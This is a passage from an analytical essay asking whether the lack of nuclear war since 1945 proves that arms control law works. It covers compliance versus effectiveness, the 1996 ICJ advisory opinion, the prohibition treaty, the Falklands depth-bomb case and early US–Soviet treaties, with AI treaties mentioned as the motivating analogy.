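# Does the absence of nuclear war since 1945 show that arms control law works?

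## The argument, and what it means for a law to be effective

The United States dropped nuclear weapons on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded one in war since. Over the same period, governments have built up arms control law, meaning binding international rules on the possession, number, testing, spread or use of weapons. Some people conclude from these two facts that treaties can hold back dangerous technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Whether they are right depends on what the law required and what states would have done without it.

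Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not publicly acknowledge its arsenal. The latest published count, in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is about 12,187 warheads worldwide in January 2026. SIPRI's figures are estimates, because governments disclose little and some have begun to disclose less. Military stockpiles held about 9,745 of these warheads for potential use, including some 4,012 already with operational missiles and aircraft, so a shortage of weapons does not explain the absence of nuclear war. The world total has mostly fallen since the Cold War as Russia and the United States dismantle retired warheads, but the stockpiles are growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen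 and Korda, 2026) puts them roughly 130 warheads above the estimate for a year earlier.

### What counts as use

"Use" here means exploding a nuclear weapon in war, and "non-use" means that nobody has done so since Nagasaki. This definition needs to be tested on cases that are hard to classify.

Nuclear-armed states have exploded many weapons in tests. A test is physically the same event as an attack, and people downwind have suffered for it, but it does not break the record of non-use because it is not aimed at an enemy. Threats are harder to exclude, because a government that warns an adversary of nuclear attack is getting something out of its weapons. Deterrence (preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit it) consists of such warnings. Threats could fairly be called a kind of use, but then states have been using nuclear weapons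 continuously since 1945, and there is no restraint for the law to explain.

Weapons on alert fall outside the definition too. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles on high operational alert, but this is only preparation for use. The closest recent case is the Oreshnik, a Russian intermediate-range missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Russia has fired it at Ukraine with conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026. These attacks do not count because no nuclear weapon exploded.

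Under this narrow meaning, the record is a count of zero, and a quiet year counts the same as a year of crisis. Researchers can study what prevents ordinary wars by comparing years and regions that had many with those that had few, but they can't do that for nuclear war.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the reasoning from Nagasaki to AI treaties runs like this:

1. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945.
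2. In that time international law regulated the use of nuclear weapons, or the conditions that make their use more or less likely.
3. The law was a substantial cause of the restraint.
4. So arms control law is effective.
5. So similar law could restrain AI.

In conversation, people tend to skip the middle of the argument and go from the first line to the fourth or fifth. The first premise is secure once "use" is defined. The second can be checked mostly by reading treaties and court opinions. The third is a claim about causes, which neither the length of time without nuclear war nor the treaty texts can establish.

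Suppose every nuclear-armed government held back only because its enemy would have destroyed its cities in return. The first two premises would still be true, since there would have been no nuclear war and the treaties would have been in force. But tearing up every treaty in 1975 would have made no difference, so the claim that law was a substantial cause would be false, and non-use would not support either conclusion. Still, "substantial" sets a fairly low bar. Law was a substantial cause if nuclear use would have been appreciably more likely without it, even if other causes mattered more.

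Some people who spent their careers on arms control claim no more than that. In *Why No Mushroom Clouds?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, credited arms control with ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere, cutting the superpowers' arsenals, and keeping Washington and Moscow talking when they had few other channels. He also credited deterrence, but he called all of these "insufficient explanations" and added the judgement of individual officers and luck. He did not try to say how much each had contributed, which the third premise depends on.

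The last two steps also have gaps. Success with one weapon would not show that arms control law works in general, and the word "similar" in the fifth line is justified only if AI resembles nuclear weapons in whatever respects made the law work.

### Compliance and effectiveness

Much of the confusion comes from treating compliance and effectiveness as the same thing. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala distinguishes them in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (2000). Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whether or not the rule caused it. Effectiveness is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rule.

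Compliance with a law can differ greatly from the law's effectiveness, as an invented example shows. Ten boats fish a lake, and each lands 8 tonnes a week because its nets hold no more. The local council sets a weekly limit of 10 tonnes per boat. Every boat complies, but the catch stays at 8 tonnes, so the rule has no effect. A year later the council lowers the limit to 4 tonnes, and each crew cuts its catch to 5. Every boat is now breaking the rule, but the rule has reduced each boat's catch by 3 tonnes a week.

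The first half of that story happened at sea. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, Raustiala writes, the total quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, and the effect on behaviour was close to zero. (Even the paper record was partly false, since the Soviet Union systematically falsified its catch data.)

Under this definition, a rule is effective if it changed behaviour in the desired direction, whether or not it solved the problem. A treaty that made leaders somewhat less willing to use nuclear weapons would be effective even if the danger stayed high.

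Since 1945 every state has behaved as a rule against nuclear use would require, including states that accept no such rule. We can't tell from this what effect the rule had, because that depends on how many nuclear attacks there would have been without the law. If there would have been none, the law had no effect on use, but if it prevented even one, its effect was enormous.

### Why well-kept treaties may prove little

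Checking whether states keep the treaties they have joined avoids this problem but runs into a second one, the selection effect. This error arises when the states that join a treaty are those that would have behaved as it asks anyway. International law is especially prone to it because, with few exceptions, a treaty binds only the states that agree to it. South Africa is a clear example. It dismantled its nuclear weapons before it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and it complied with the treaty afterwards. *Evaluating the NPT* (Ford, 2014), by a former American diplomat, attributes the decision to disarm mainly to the white minority government's wish to be rid of the weapons before it handed over power.

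States also choose what a treaty contains. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, arguing against what they called the managerial school. Scholars of that school had found that states mostly keep their treaties with very little enforcement, and had concluded that the remedy for the occasional lapse is clearer drafting, technical help and consultation rather than punishment. Downs and colleagues disputed that conclusion rather than the finding itself, which few people questioned. The political scientist Beth Simmons notes that even Hans Morgenthau, who explained state conduct by power and interest, accepted that compliance was fairly widespread.

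They make the point with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who favours budget cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than they used to, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts few wrong notes in either district and decides that rehearsals are useless. But she has overlooked that orchestras play easier music when they rehearse less. In the same way, governments that expect trouble keeping a strict treaty will negotiate a lax one and then comply with it.

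A treaty's "depth of cooperation" is the difference between what it requires states to do and what they would have done without it. The paper links depth to punishment with a model in which two countries both gain if they cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. Both start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent survives if a country that cheats faces two rounds of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the reward for cheating grows faster than the reward for complying, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and do not describe any real treaty. The important result is that deep treaties need credible punishment, and states that will not punish end up with shallow ones.

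Some of the evidence comes from nuclear arms control. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States was building none, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. SALT II, the follow-up, required cuts in launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both superpowers could have complied fully while carrying on much as planned. The naval treaty that the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s restricted them much more, and they broke it repeatedly. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced.

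Downs and colleagues report some cases that fit the thesis poorly. The strategic arms reduction treaty known as START cut the warheads it covered by about 40 per cent with no provision for enforcement. They were reluctant to credit the treaty with the whole cut, because the baseline came from the past behaviour of the Soviet Union, which no longer existed. That doubt is reasonable, but not knowing what Moscow would have done without START also makes it impossible to say that the treaty was shallow. In a follow-up, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs (1998) reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements. This fits the theory well, though pollution is very different from nuclear war, and a correlation cannot show that the deep agreements would have failed without their penalties.

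Depth is also an incomplete measure, because how much a treaty changed states' conduct may differ greatly from how much good the change did. The "Hot Line" agreement of 1963, which gave Washington and Moscow a direct line for emergencies, required almost nothing of either side, so neither had a reason to cheat. If it cleared up one misunderstanding in a crisis, it did more good than many painful cuts. A shallow treaty may therefore have helped to prevent nuclear war, but a high rate of compliance with it is not evidence that it did.

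Chayes and Chayes (1993) had already published the best answer from the managerial side in *On Compliance*, and they were more careful about the statistics than their critics' summary suggests. They denied that anyone could measure the general level of compliance, and asked how Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should weigh against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also accepted that a state need not sign a treaty that goes against its interests, but they rejected the idea that those interests are fixed before the talks begin. Ministries, military staffs and intelligence agencies argue with one another for months or years as they prepare for a negotiation, and governments then do the same with each other during the talks. In the process, states "explore, redefine, and sometimes discover their interests". If so, a treaty that seems to require little when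 it is signed may come at the end of a process that has already changed a good deal, and measuring its effect from the day of signature will leave out those earlier changes.

After signature, a treaty can also make a prohibited act more damaging to the state that commits it. Chayes and Chayes argue that without the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, a Soviet defence system would have drawn a limited American response. The same system built in breach of the treaty would have provoked general hostility and put all cooperation at risk for years.

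Both points are plausible, but neither justifies inferring from compliance that a law is effective. Researchers would have to look in a negotiation's archives for signs that it changed what a government wanted, because compliance figures cannot show this. The missile-defence example is a forecast of how Washington would have reacted, and in it the law works partly through fear of the other side's response. Xinyuan Dai, another political scientist, draws a similar lesson from the critics' own paper, that states kept some of the American–Soviet agreements partly because they expected punishment for any dramatic breach, although the texts provided for none. Law and deterrence may therefore be harder to separate than the five-step argument assumes, since the treaty defines a breach and the threat of punishment discourages it. Chayes and Chayes also cite the great effort that states put into negotiating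 as evidence that they feel bound by the result. They concede that some of this effort goes into limiting the state's own commitment, which is what their critics would expect.

### Four tests

If compliance settles so little, the third premise needs other evidence. Four questions can supply some.

One test is whether the law came before the restraint, since a cause has to precede its effect. When the NPT came into force in 1970, nuclear weapons had already gone unused for more than twenty-four years, so the treaty cannot have started that restraint. This test only addresses origins, and a later law can still help sustain a restraint that began for other reasons.

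One test of a law is whether states bound by it behaved differently from states not bound by it. Ideally, the evidence comes from something close to an experiment, in which the rule changes and little else does. Raustiala gives the example of Montana, which replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably. Most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months. Many of these were visitors whom the lack of a limit may have attracted. The old limit had been restraining a small minority. Similarly, a law on nuclear weapons that made no difference to eight governments but stopped the ninth would have done its job. The selection effect weakens any such comparison between states, since those that accept a rule may already differ from the rest.

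*Did decision-makers cite the law when they held back?* Minutes of private meetings are better evidence than speeches, because a leader who held back out of fear may prefer to cite principle in public. Minutes that don't mention the law are ambiguous. Chayes and Chayes point out that officials tend to follow an established rule as routine, without reopening the question, so a rule that works this way will seldom appear in the minutes. Evidence that leaders discussed the law and then dismissed it would count more strongly against its influence than no mention at all.

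*Would another cause have been enough?* This question is the hardest of the four because it requires a judgement about events that never happened. If fear of retaliation alone would have stopped a given attack, the law made no difference to that decision, even if people invoked it sincerely. The question is most useful where the other cause was weak, especially when a nuclear-armed state faced an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Restraint in those cases needs another explanation, and law is one possibility.

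### Non-use and non-proliferation

These tests give usable answers only when applied to one outcome at a time. People often fail to separate the non-use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945 from the small number of states that have acquired them. The NPT is the main treaty against proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Its first two articles forbid the states with recognised arsenals from handing weapons over and the other members from acquiring them. No article forbids a state that has nuclear weapons from using them.

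It is easy to confuse not using nuclear weapons with not developing them. In a passage on compliance that requires no change from states, Raustiala describes the NPT as obliging many of them to continue not using or developing nuclear weapons. This wording does little harm for most members, since a state without nuclear weapons cannot use them. For the states that have them, it implies a ban on use that the treaty does not contain.

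Non-proliferation and non-use have each occurred without the other. In August 1945 only one state had nuclear weapons, and it used them twice. Nine states now have them, and none has used them since. India and Pakistan had both built arsenals outside the NPT long before they fought a brief armed conflict in May 2025. India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. Neither side used nuclear weapons, and SIPRI reports that both took steps to avoid escalation.

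Ford judges it "all but certain" that the NPT has helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though he doubts that anyone can say by how much. Even the strongest version of that claim would establish the third premise only if fewer nuclear-armed states meant fewer occasions for nuclear use. This is plausible, since every new arsenal brings new rivalries, new commanders and new chances of accident, but it needs a separate argument. A firm believer in deterrence would reply that the United States lost its freedom to use the bomb only when a second state acquired one.

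## Whether international law has forbidden the use of nuclear weapons

The NPT does not forbid the use of nuclear weapons, so anyone who credits law with the absence of nuclear war has to point to another rule. Several rules restrict their use, and some of these bind every nuclear-armed state, but those states have never accepted a complete ban. The most authoritative survey of the rules is *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The opinion is not binding, but it sets out what the judges took the existing law to be.

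### The UN Charter and the rules of war

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids every member, including all nine nuclear-armed states, to threaten or use force against another state's territory or independence. The main exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and military action by the Security Council. These rules apply to every weapon, so an attack meant to seize a province would be illegal whether it used nuclear weapons or tanks.

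A state that defends itself may use only force that is necessary and proportionate to the attack. Some governments argued that nuclear weapons could never be proportionate, because a nuclear exchange would probably escalate. The International Court of Justice (1996) held instead that proportionality might not rule out nuclear self-defence in every case, but that states must consider the risk of devastation when they judge what is proportionate.

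Threatening an attack is illegal if the attack itself would be illegal, and no government told the judges otherwise. Deterrence is therefore lawful only where carrying out the threat would be lawful. The judges declined to say whether the policies of the nuclear-armed states meet that condition.

Once fighting begins, the rules of war (international humanitarian law) also apply, and they bind the victim of aggression as much as the aggressor. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may not attack civilians or use weapons that strike civilian and military targets indiscriminately. Another rule forbids causing soldiers more suffering than the military purpose requires. The rule of proportionality, which differs from proportionality in self-defence, forbids attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Using a nuclear weapon to sink a warship far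 out at sea might satisfy these rules, but firing the same weapon at a barracks in a city almost certainly would not.

These rules are customary law, so they bind every state whether or not it has ratified the treaties that contain them. Most of the rules are older than nuclear weapons, but no government argued that this exempts the weapons from them. Britain, Russia and the United States each told the Court that the law of war governs nuclear weapons. The rules therefore apply to nuclear use even by India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which have accepted few of the treaties on nuclear weapons.

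Some governments argued that older treaties banned nuclear weapons outright. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid "poison or poisoned weapons", the Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids poisonous gases and "analogous" materials, and radiation arguably poisons people. The judges rejected this argument because states had always applied these treaties to weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. They also found no ban in treaties on the right to life, genocide or the environment. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group as such, and a court could establish that intent only from the circumstances of a particular attack.

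### Promises to particular states

The five nuclear-weapon states have also accepted narrower rules that deal specifically with nuclear weapons. The clearest is Protocol II to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. All five have ratified the protocol, which legally binds them "not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons" against the treaty's members.

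The nuclear-weapon states attached statements to their promise not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Britain declared that it would be free to reconsider if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-weapon state, and the United States made a similar statement. France preserved its right of self-defence, and the Soviet Union reserved a right to review its obligations. China repeated its general promise never to use nuclear weapons first. No Latin American member objected to these statements. The conditions leave room for argument in an extreme case, but they do not reduce the promise to an expression of goodwill.

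States that join a protocol to the Treaty of Rarotonga (1985) make a similar promise to states in the South Pacific. When the International Court of Justice gave its opinion, China and Russia were parties to the protocol, while Britain, France and the United States had signed but not ratified it. Britain and France ratified it soon afterwards.

The widest promises date from April 1995, when NPT members were about to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. In separate statements, the five nuclear-weapon states promised not to use nuclear weapons against NPT members that had none. All except China made an exception if such a state, in alliance with a nuclear-weapon state, attacked them or their allies. The Security Council welcomed the statements in a unanimous resolution. Because they are unilateral declarations rather than a treaty, lawyers disagree about how far they are legally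 binding.

None of these promises covers an attack by one nuclear-armed state on another, so they did not forbid the war people feared most, between the United States and the Soviet Union. They may also be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. It is hard to name a Latin American state that any of the five was likely to attack with nuclear weapons, so the promise may have constrained them very little.

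### What the judges decided in 1996

Two UN bodies had put questions to the Court. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the organisation's own constitution. The judges refused to answer because they found they had no jurisdiction. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked a broader question, whether international law permits states to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, "in any circumstance". The Assembly voted to send this question to the Court by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions. Britain, France, Russia and the United States voted against.

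The judges voted thirteen to one to answer the Assembly. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the United Nations' summary of the opinion, gives the vote on each part of the reply.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it as such | 11 to 3 |
| Nuclear force that breaches the Charter's ban on force and fails the conditions for self-defence is unlawful | Unanimous |
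| Any threat or use should also comply with the rules of war and with specific undertakings on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would generally be contrary to the rules of war, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence | 7 to 7, carried by the president's casting vote |
| States must pursue, and bring to a conclusion, negotiations on nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

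The tied vote concerned an "extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival would be at stake. The seven judges who voted against had very different reasons, so the tie was not an even split between judges who would allow nuclear use and judges who would forbid it. Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought every use unlawful, while Stephen Schwebel and Gilbert Guillaume thought some uses could be lawful. Mohamed Shahabuddeen wanted a definite answer one way or the other. Shigeru Oda thought the Court should have declined to give an opinion. Rosalyn Higgins objected that her colleagues had not shown their reasoning and had not needed to leave the point open.

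The statement that use would "generally" be unlawful had more support than the vote suggests. Koroma agreed with all of it except the word "generally", and Schwebel called it "not unreasonable". The doubt about national survival was more divisive, even among those who voted for it. Carl-August Fleischhauer, one of the seven in favour, wrote that the Court should have recognised nuclear weapons as a possible last resort for a state facing destruction.

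The judges also considered whether non-use had itself become law. A customary rule requires a consistent practice and *opinio juris*, a belief among states that the law requires the practice. Half a century without a nuclear attack met the first requirement, and the states that wanted a ban argued that it also showed the belief. States that defended nuclear use replied that they had always reserved the right to use the weapons, and that they had not done so because "circumstances that might justify their use have fortunately not arisen". The Court found no shared belief, because states were deeply divided. General Assembly resolutions since 1961 had condemned nuclear use as illegal, but several had passed with many negative votes and abstentions.

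This exchange is weak evidence against the view that non-use is a success of law. The governments that had held back denied that a legal duty was the reason, but they were arguing a case, and admitting to a sense of legal duty would have helped to create such a duty.

The opinion left several other questions open besides the case of national survival. The judges did not say when a state's survival is at stake, and they did not rule on nuclear reprisals except to note that these, too, would have to be proportionate. They also reached no view on small, "clean" attacks with low-yield weapons. The states that defended such attacks had not specified when they would be justified or shown that they would not escalate into all-out nuclear war.

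### How each side reads the opinion

Those who think the law forbids nearly all nuclear use rely on the word "generally" and on the judges' remark that nuclear weapons seem "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules of war. They can also quote the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, whose casting vote carried the disputed paragraph. He warned against treating its second half as permission, and wrote that even a state fighting for survival could not exempt itself from humanitarian law. Weeramantry went further, arguing that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act that might destroy the civilisation the system belonged to.

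The Court's ruling covered the threat and use of nuclear weapons. It did not make possession illegal, and several judges would not have voted for it if it had. Campaigners sometimes overstate the ruling. *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a factsheet from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says the Court ruled that "nuclear weapons are generally illegal".

The nuclear-armed states that took part argued that the legality of using nuclear weapons depends on the particular attack. Britain told the Court that a low-yield weapon used against warships at sea, or troops in a thinly populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. Defenders of this position also argued that it would be odd for the NPT to accept that five states have nuclear weapons if every use were already illegal, and that a promise not to use them against particular countries would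 add nothing to a general ban. In his separate opinion, Guillaume reasoned that if the law gives no guidance when a state's survival is at stake, the state remains free to act, so the Court had implicitly accepted deterrence as legal.

The broader reading is persuasive for the large attacks that most people picture when they think of nuclear war. Even Schwebel, who defended some nuclear threats as lawful and desirable, denied that it could be lawful to kill many millions of people indiscriminately and make much of the earth uninhabitable. On a single small strike against an isolated military target, the nuclear-armed states have the stronger argument, which is that no rule clearly forbids it. Guillaume's inference is less convincing, because the judges said they could not decide whether such use would be lawful, and that does not amount to ruling that it would be.

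The United States has since said publicly that its war plans must follow the law. Guidance it announced in 2013 requires nuclear plans to respect distinction and proportionality and to seek to minimise harm to civilians. In *The Rule of Law and the Role of Strategy in U.S. Nuclear Doctrine* (2021), the political scientist Scott Sagan and the legal scholar Allen Weiner argued that if planners take this guidance seriously, the United States may not aim at cities, even in reprisal for an attack on American cities. That would rule out "minimum deterrence", a strategy that relies on a small arsenal aimed at an enemy's population. Proportionality would permit some nuclear attacks on military targets and forbid others. Planners would also have to choose a conventional weapon, or the lowest nuclear yield that would work, and they could not try to kill an enemy's entire political leadership.

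These demanding conditions show that the law of war can enter nuclear planning in some detail. But much of the argument concerns what the principles require when properly applied, and outsiders cannot inspect the plans to see whether officers apply them that way. The guidance also came sixty-eight years after Nagasaki, so it explains little of the absence of nuclear war since 1945. A more lawful plan does not necessarily make nuclear war less likely either, because a president might find it easier to order a small strike on a remote base than the destruction of a city.

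### The prohibition treaty

The only treaty that bans nuclear weapons everywhere and in all circumstances is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017 and which came into force in January 2021. It forbids its members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* reports that supporters say the treaty closes a "legal gap", because the NPT does not expressly outlaw the weapons. In saying this, supporters concede that earlier law contained no complete ban.

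By late 2025, more than half the world's states had signed or joined the nuclear ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear ban treaty crosses majority threshold* (2025). When its first review conference met in New York a year later, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure human control* (2026). Another 46 countries sent observers, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

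None of them has joined, so the treaty does not bind them. In a joint statement quoted in a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the five nuclear-weapon states said that the treaty "will not be binding on our countries" and that they reject any claim that it contributes to customary law. They reject that claim as a precaution, so that if a ban did become customary law, they could argue that it did not apply to them because they had consistently objected.

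The treaty's membership is also a clear case of the selection effect. Rethink Priorities counted 40 states whose policies the treaty would forbid because they had nuclear weapons, hosted them or relied on an ally's. All of them boycotted the negotiations except the Netherlands, whose parliament had required the government to attend. Most of the 79 states that supported the treaty when the study appeared had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. All but three belonged to the NPT, and 70 per cent belonged to a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone.

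Supporters of the treaty hope to influence states that have not joined it. At the conference, Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gave two recent examples. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened a law on compensation for victims of its own. Even if the conference prompted both, they concern harm from past tests, and neither restricts future use. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the parties called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control as AI enters command and early-warning systems. The parties could not require this, because no nuclear-armed state had joined the treaty.

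### Whether the law came before the restraint

Some of the treaties usually proposed as the origin of non-use came too late to have started it. When governments signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, on 5 August 1963, the world had gone almost eighteen years without a nuclear attack, and the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis were already over. Twenty-four and a half years had passed when the NPT came into force in March 1970. When the prohibition treaty came into force in January 2021, more than seventy-five of the eighty-one years since Nagasaki had passed.

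The promises to particular states also came too late to have started the restraint. The Treaty of Tlatelolco dates from 1967, and the general assurances that accompanied the NPT's extension date from 1995.

A defender of the law can reply that the general rules of war are much older. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, governments condemned weapons that uselessly aggravate suffering. The Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 limited the means of injuring an enemy. The 1899 text also included the Martens Clause, which keeps civilians and soldiers under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no specific treaty applies. Governments signed the UN Charter in June 1945, some six weeks before Hiroshima. The timing test cannot rule out any of these as a cause of non-use.

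But the age of the Hague rules alone does little to support the reply. They were in force in August 1945 and did not prevent the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Because they were in force both when the United States used nuclear weapons and when it held back, they cannot by themselves explain the difference.

The defender might answer, with some justification, that the rules grew stronger after the war. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leaders, held that all civilised nations recognised the Hague rules, and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 added protection for civilians. But the governments that negotiated at Geneva in 1949, and again in the 1970s, set aside the question of nuclear weapons. Weeramantry described the 1996 opinion as the first time an international court had expressly held nuclear weapons subject to these limits. The law may have influenced leaders before then,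 but we can only find out by looking at particular decisions.

### British depth charges in the Falklands war

In April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and Britain sent a naval force to recover them. Four of the ships carried nuclear depth bombs, designed to destroy submarines, as part of their standard armament. The Buenos Aires Times puts the total taken to the region at 31. Most ended up on the two aircraft carriers, with 18 on HMS *Hermes* and 12 on HMS *Invincible*, according to Declassified UK, an investigative news site. Argentina had no nuclear weapons, so Britain cannot have held back for fear of Argentine nuclear retaliation. That makes a war like this a good case for examining whether law has ever affected the use of nuclear weapons.

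Protocol I to the Treaty of Tlatelolco covers territories in the region that belong to outside powers. Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in July 1982 that it barred Britain from deploying nuclear weapons in the Falklands, their territorial waters or the airspace above them (Hansard, 1982). Protocol II contained the only treaty rule that expressly forbade Britain to use nuclear weapons against Latin American states, but it protected only members of the treaty. Argentina had not ratified the treaty, so Protocol II did not protect it during the Falklands War.

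Britain had also pledged at the United Nations in 1978 not to use nuclear weapons against states without them. MDWiki's *British nuclear weapons and the Falklands War* says this pledge covered Argentina. It may not have, because such pledges usually apply to states that have formally renounced nuclear weapons, and Argentina belonged to neither the NPT nor Tlatelolco. Officials examined the question in a six-page minute, now in the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands* files, that discusses Argentina's failure to ratify, the British pledge and the Antarctic Treaty.

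Besides the legal concerns, there was a danger, raised in another Ministry of Defence minute, that the enemy might sink or damage ships carrying the weapons. In early April the Foreign Secretary, Francis Pym, firmly backed removing the weapons, while the Defence Secretary, John Nott, wanted to delay the decision. The War Cabinet, the small group of ministers running the campaign, decided on 8 April to remove them and reversed that decision three days later, according to MDWiki. The Chiefs of Staff recommended concentrating the weapons in the carriers, and most of the weapons went south with the fleet.

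The Treaty of Tlatelolco had more influence over where the weapons went next. Lawrence Freedman, the campaign's official historian, cited by Declassified UK, records that Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher wanted ships carrying nuclear weapons kept out of territorial waters because entering them could breach the treaty. The fleet's commander later had the depth bombs moved off two supply ships, *Fort Austin* and *Resource*, to free the ships for the landing, although a Ministry of Defence minute described *Hermes* as already "chock full". The landing would take ships into waters where Protocol I barred the weapons and where Argentine aircraft could attack, so moving the bombs served both legal compliance and safety.

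RTÉ's *Nuclear arms on Falkland ships* reports that in 2003 the ministry confirmed crews had transferred weapons between ships to keep them out of the Latin American zone. A later ministry statement, which the Belgrano Inquiry's *British Use of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces from the *Daily Mail*, mentioned safety as well as the treaty. The ministry was defending its conduct, so it had an obvious reason to stress that it had obeyed the law. Thatcher's wartime instruction is better evidence, because she gave it while the ships were at sea and the decision still mattered.

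Argentina accused Britain of violating the treaty's nuclear-weapon-free zone with ships that carried nuclear weapons and with nuclear-powered submarines. It complained to OPANAL, the agency that oversees Tlatelolco. Musto, in *Tlatelolco Tested*, concludes that even a weak regional agency can play an important part after a perceived nuclear threat. OPANAL gave Argentina a forum for its complaint but had no power to stop the ships.

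The case is therefore stronger evidence that the law influences deployment than that it prevents use. Ministers and officials took a binding rule seriously in wartime, and it affected where they sent nuclear weapons. But the same government let those weapons sail to the South Atlantic, and there is little sign that the law stopped anyone from using them. The ministry said there had never been any question of using them. According to MDWiki, the War Cabinet never considered it, though Thatcher may have thought about it separately in case of a serious defeat. Britain won with conventional forces, so there was no test of whether the law would have restrained her.

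## The treaties on tests and arsenals, and whether they made war less likely

Most arms control treaties limit the number of nuclear weapons a state may deploy, the kinds it may build or the tests it may conduct. They do not regulate when it may use the weapons. If such treaties helped to prevent nuclear war, they did so indirectly, by giving leaders fewer reasons to attack or fewer chances to misread one another.

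### From the Baruch Plan to New START

The first and most ambitious proposal came in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on a new UN commission, called for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no Security Council member could veto that punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. The Soviet Union replied that governments should destroy all bombs first and settle inspection later. According to *Правила Судного дня* ("Doomsday Rules"), a history of these agreements in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Moscow saw the plan as a way to make the American nuclear monopoly permanent.

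Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb programme and admit inspectors while the United States still had its weapons, and the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. The talks failed, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the Baruch Plan would have been a far deeper agreement than any that followed.

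The superpowers began to regulate their rivalry only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, at first a teleprinter link. That August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty left underground tests legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after signing it than before.

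| Agreement | Dates | What it limited | How the parties checked it | How it ended | Rule on use in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Signed June 1963 | Nothing | Nothing to check | No end date | None |
| Partial Test Ban | Signed August 1963, in force October 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Each side's own monitoring | Still in force | None |
| SALT I interim agreement | Signed May 1972, in force October 1972 | Launchers for intercontinental and submarine-based missiles | Satellites and other national means | Expired in 1977, though both sides went on observing it | None |
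| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Signed May 1972, in force October 1972 | Missile defences, to two sites each and later one | Satellites and other national means | The United States withdrew in June 2002 | None |
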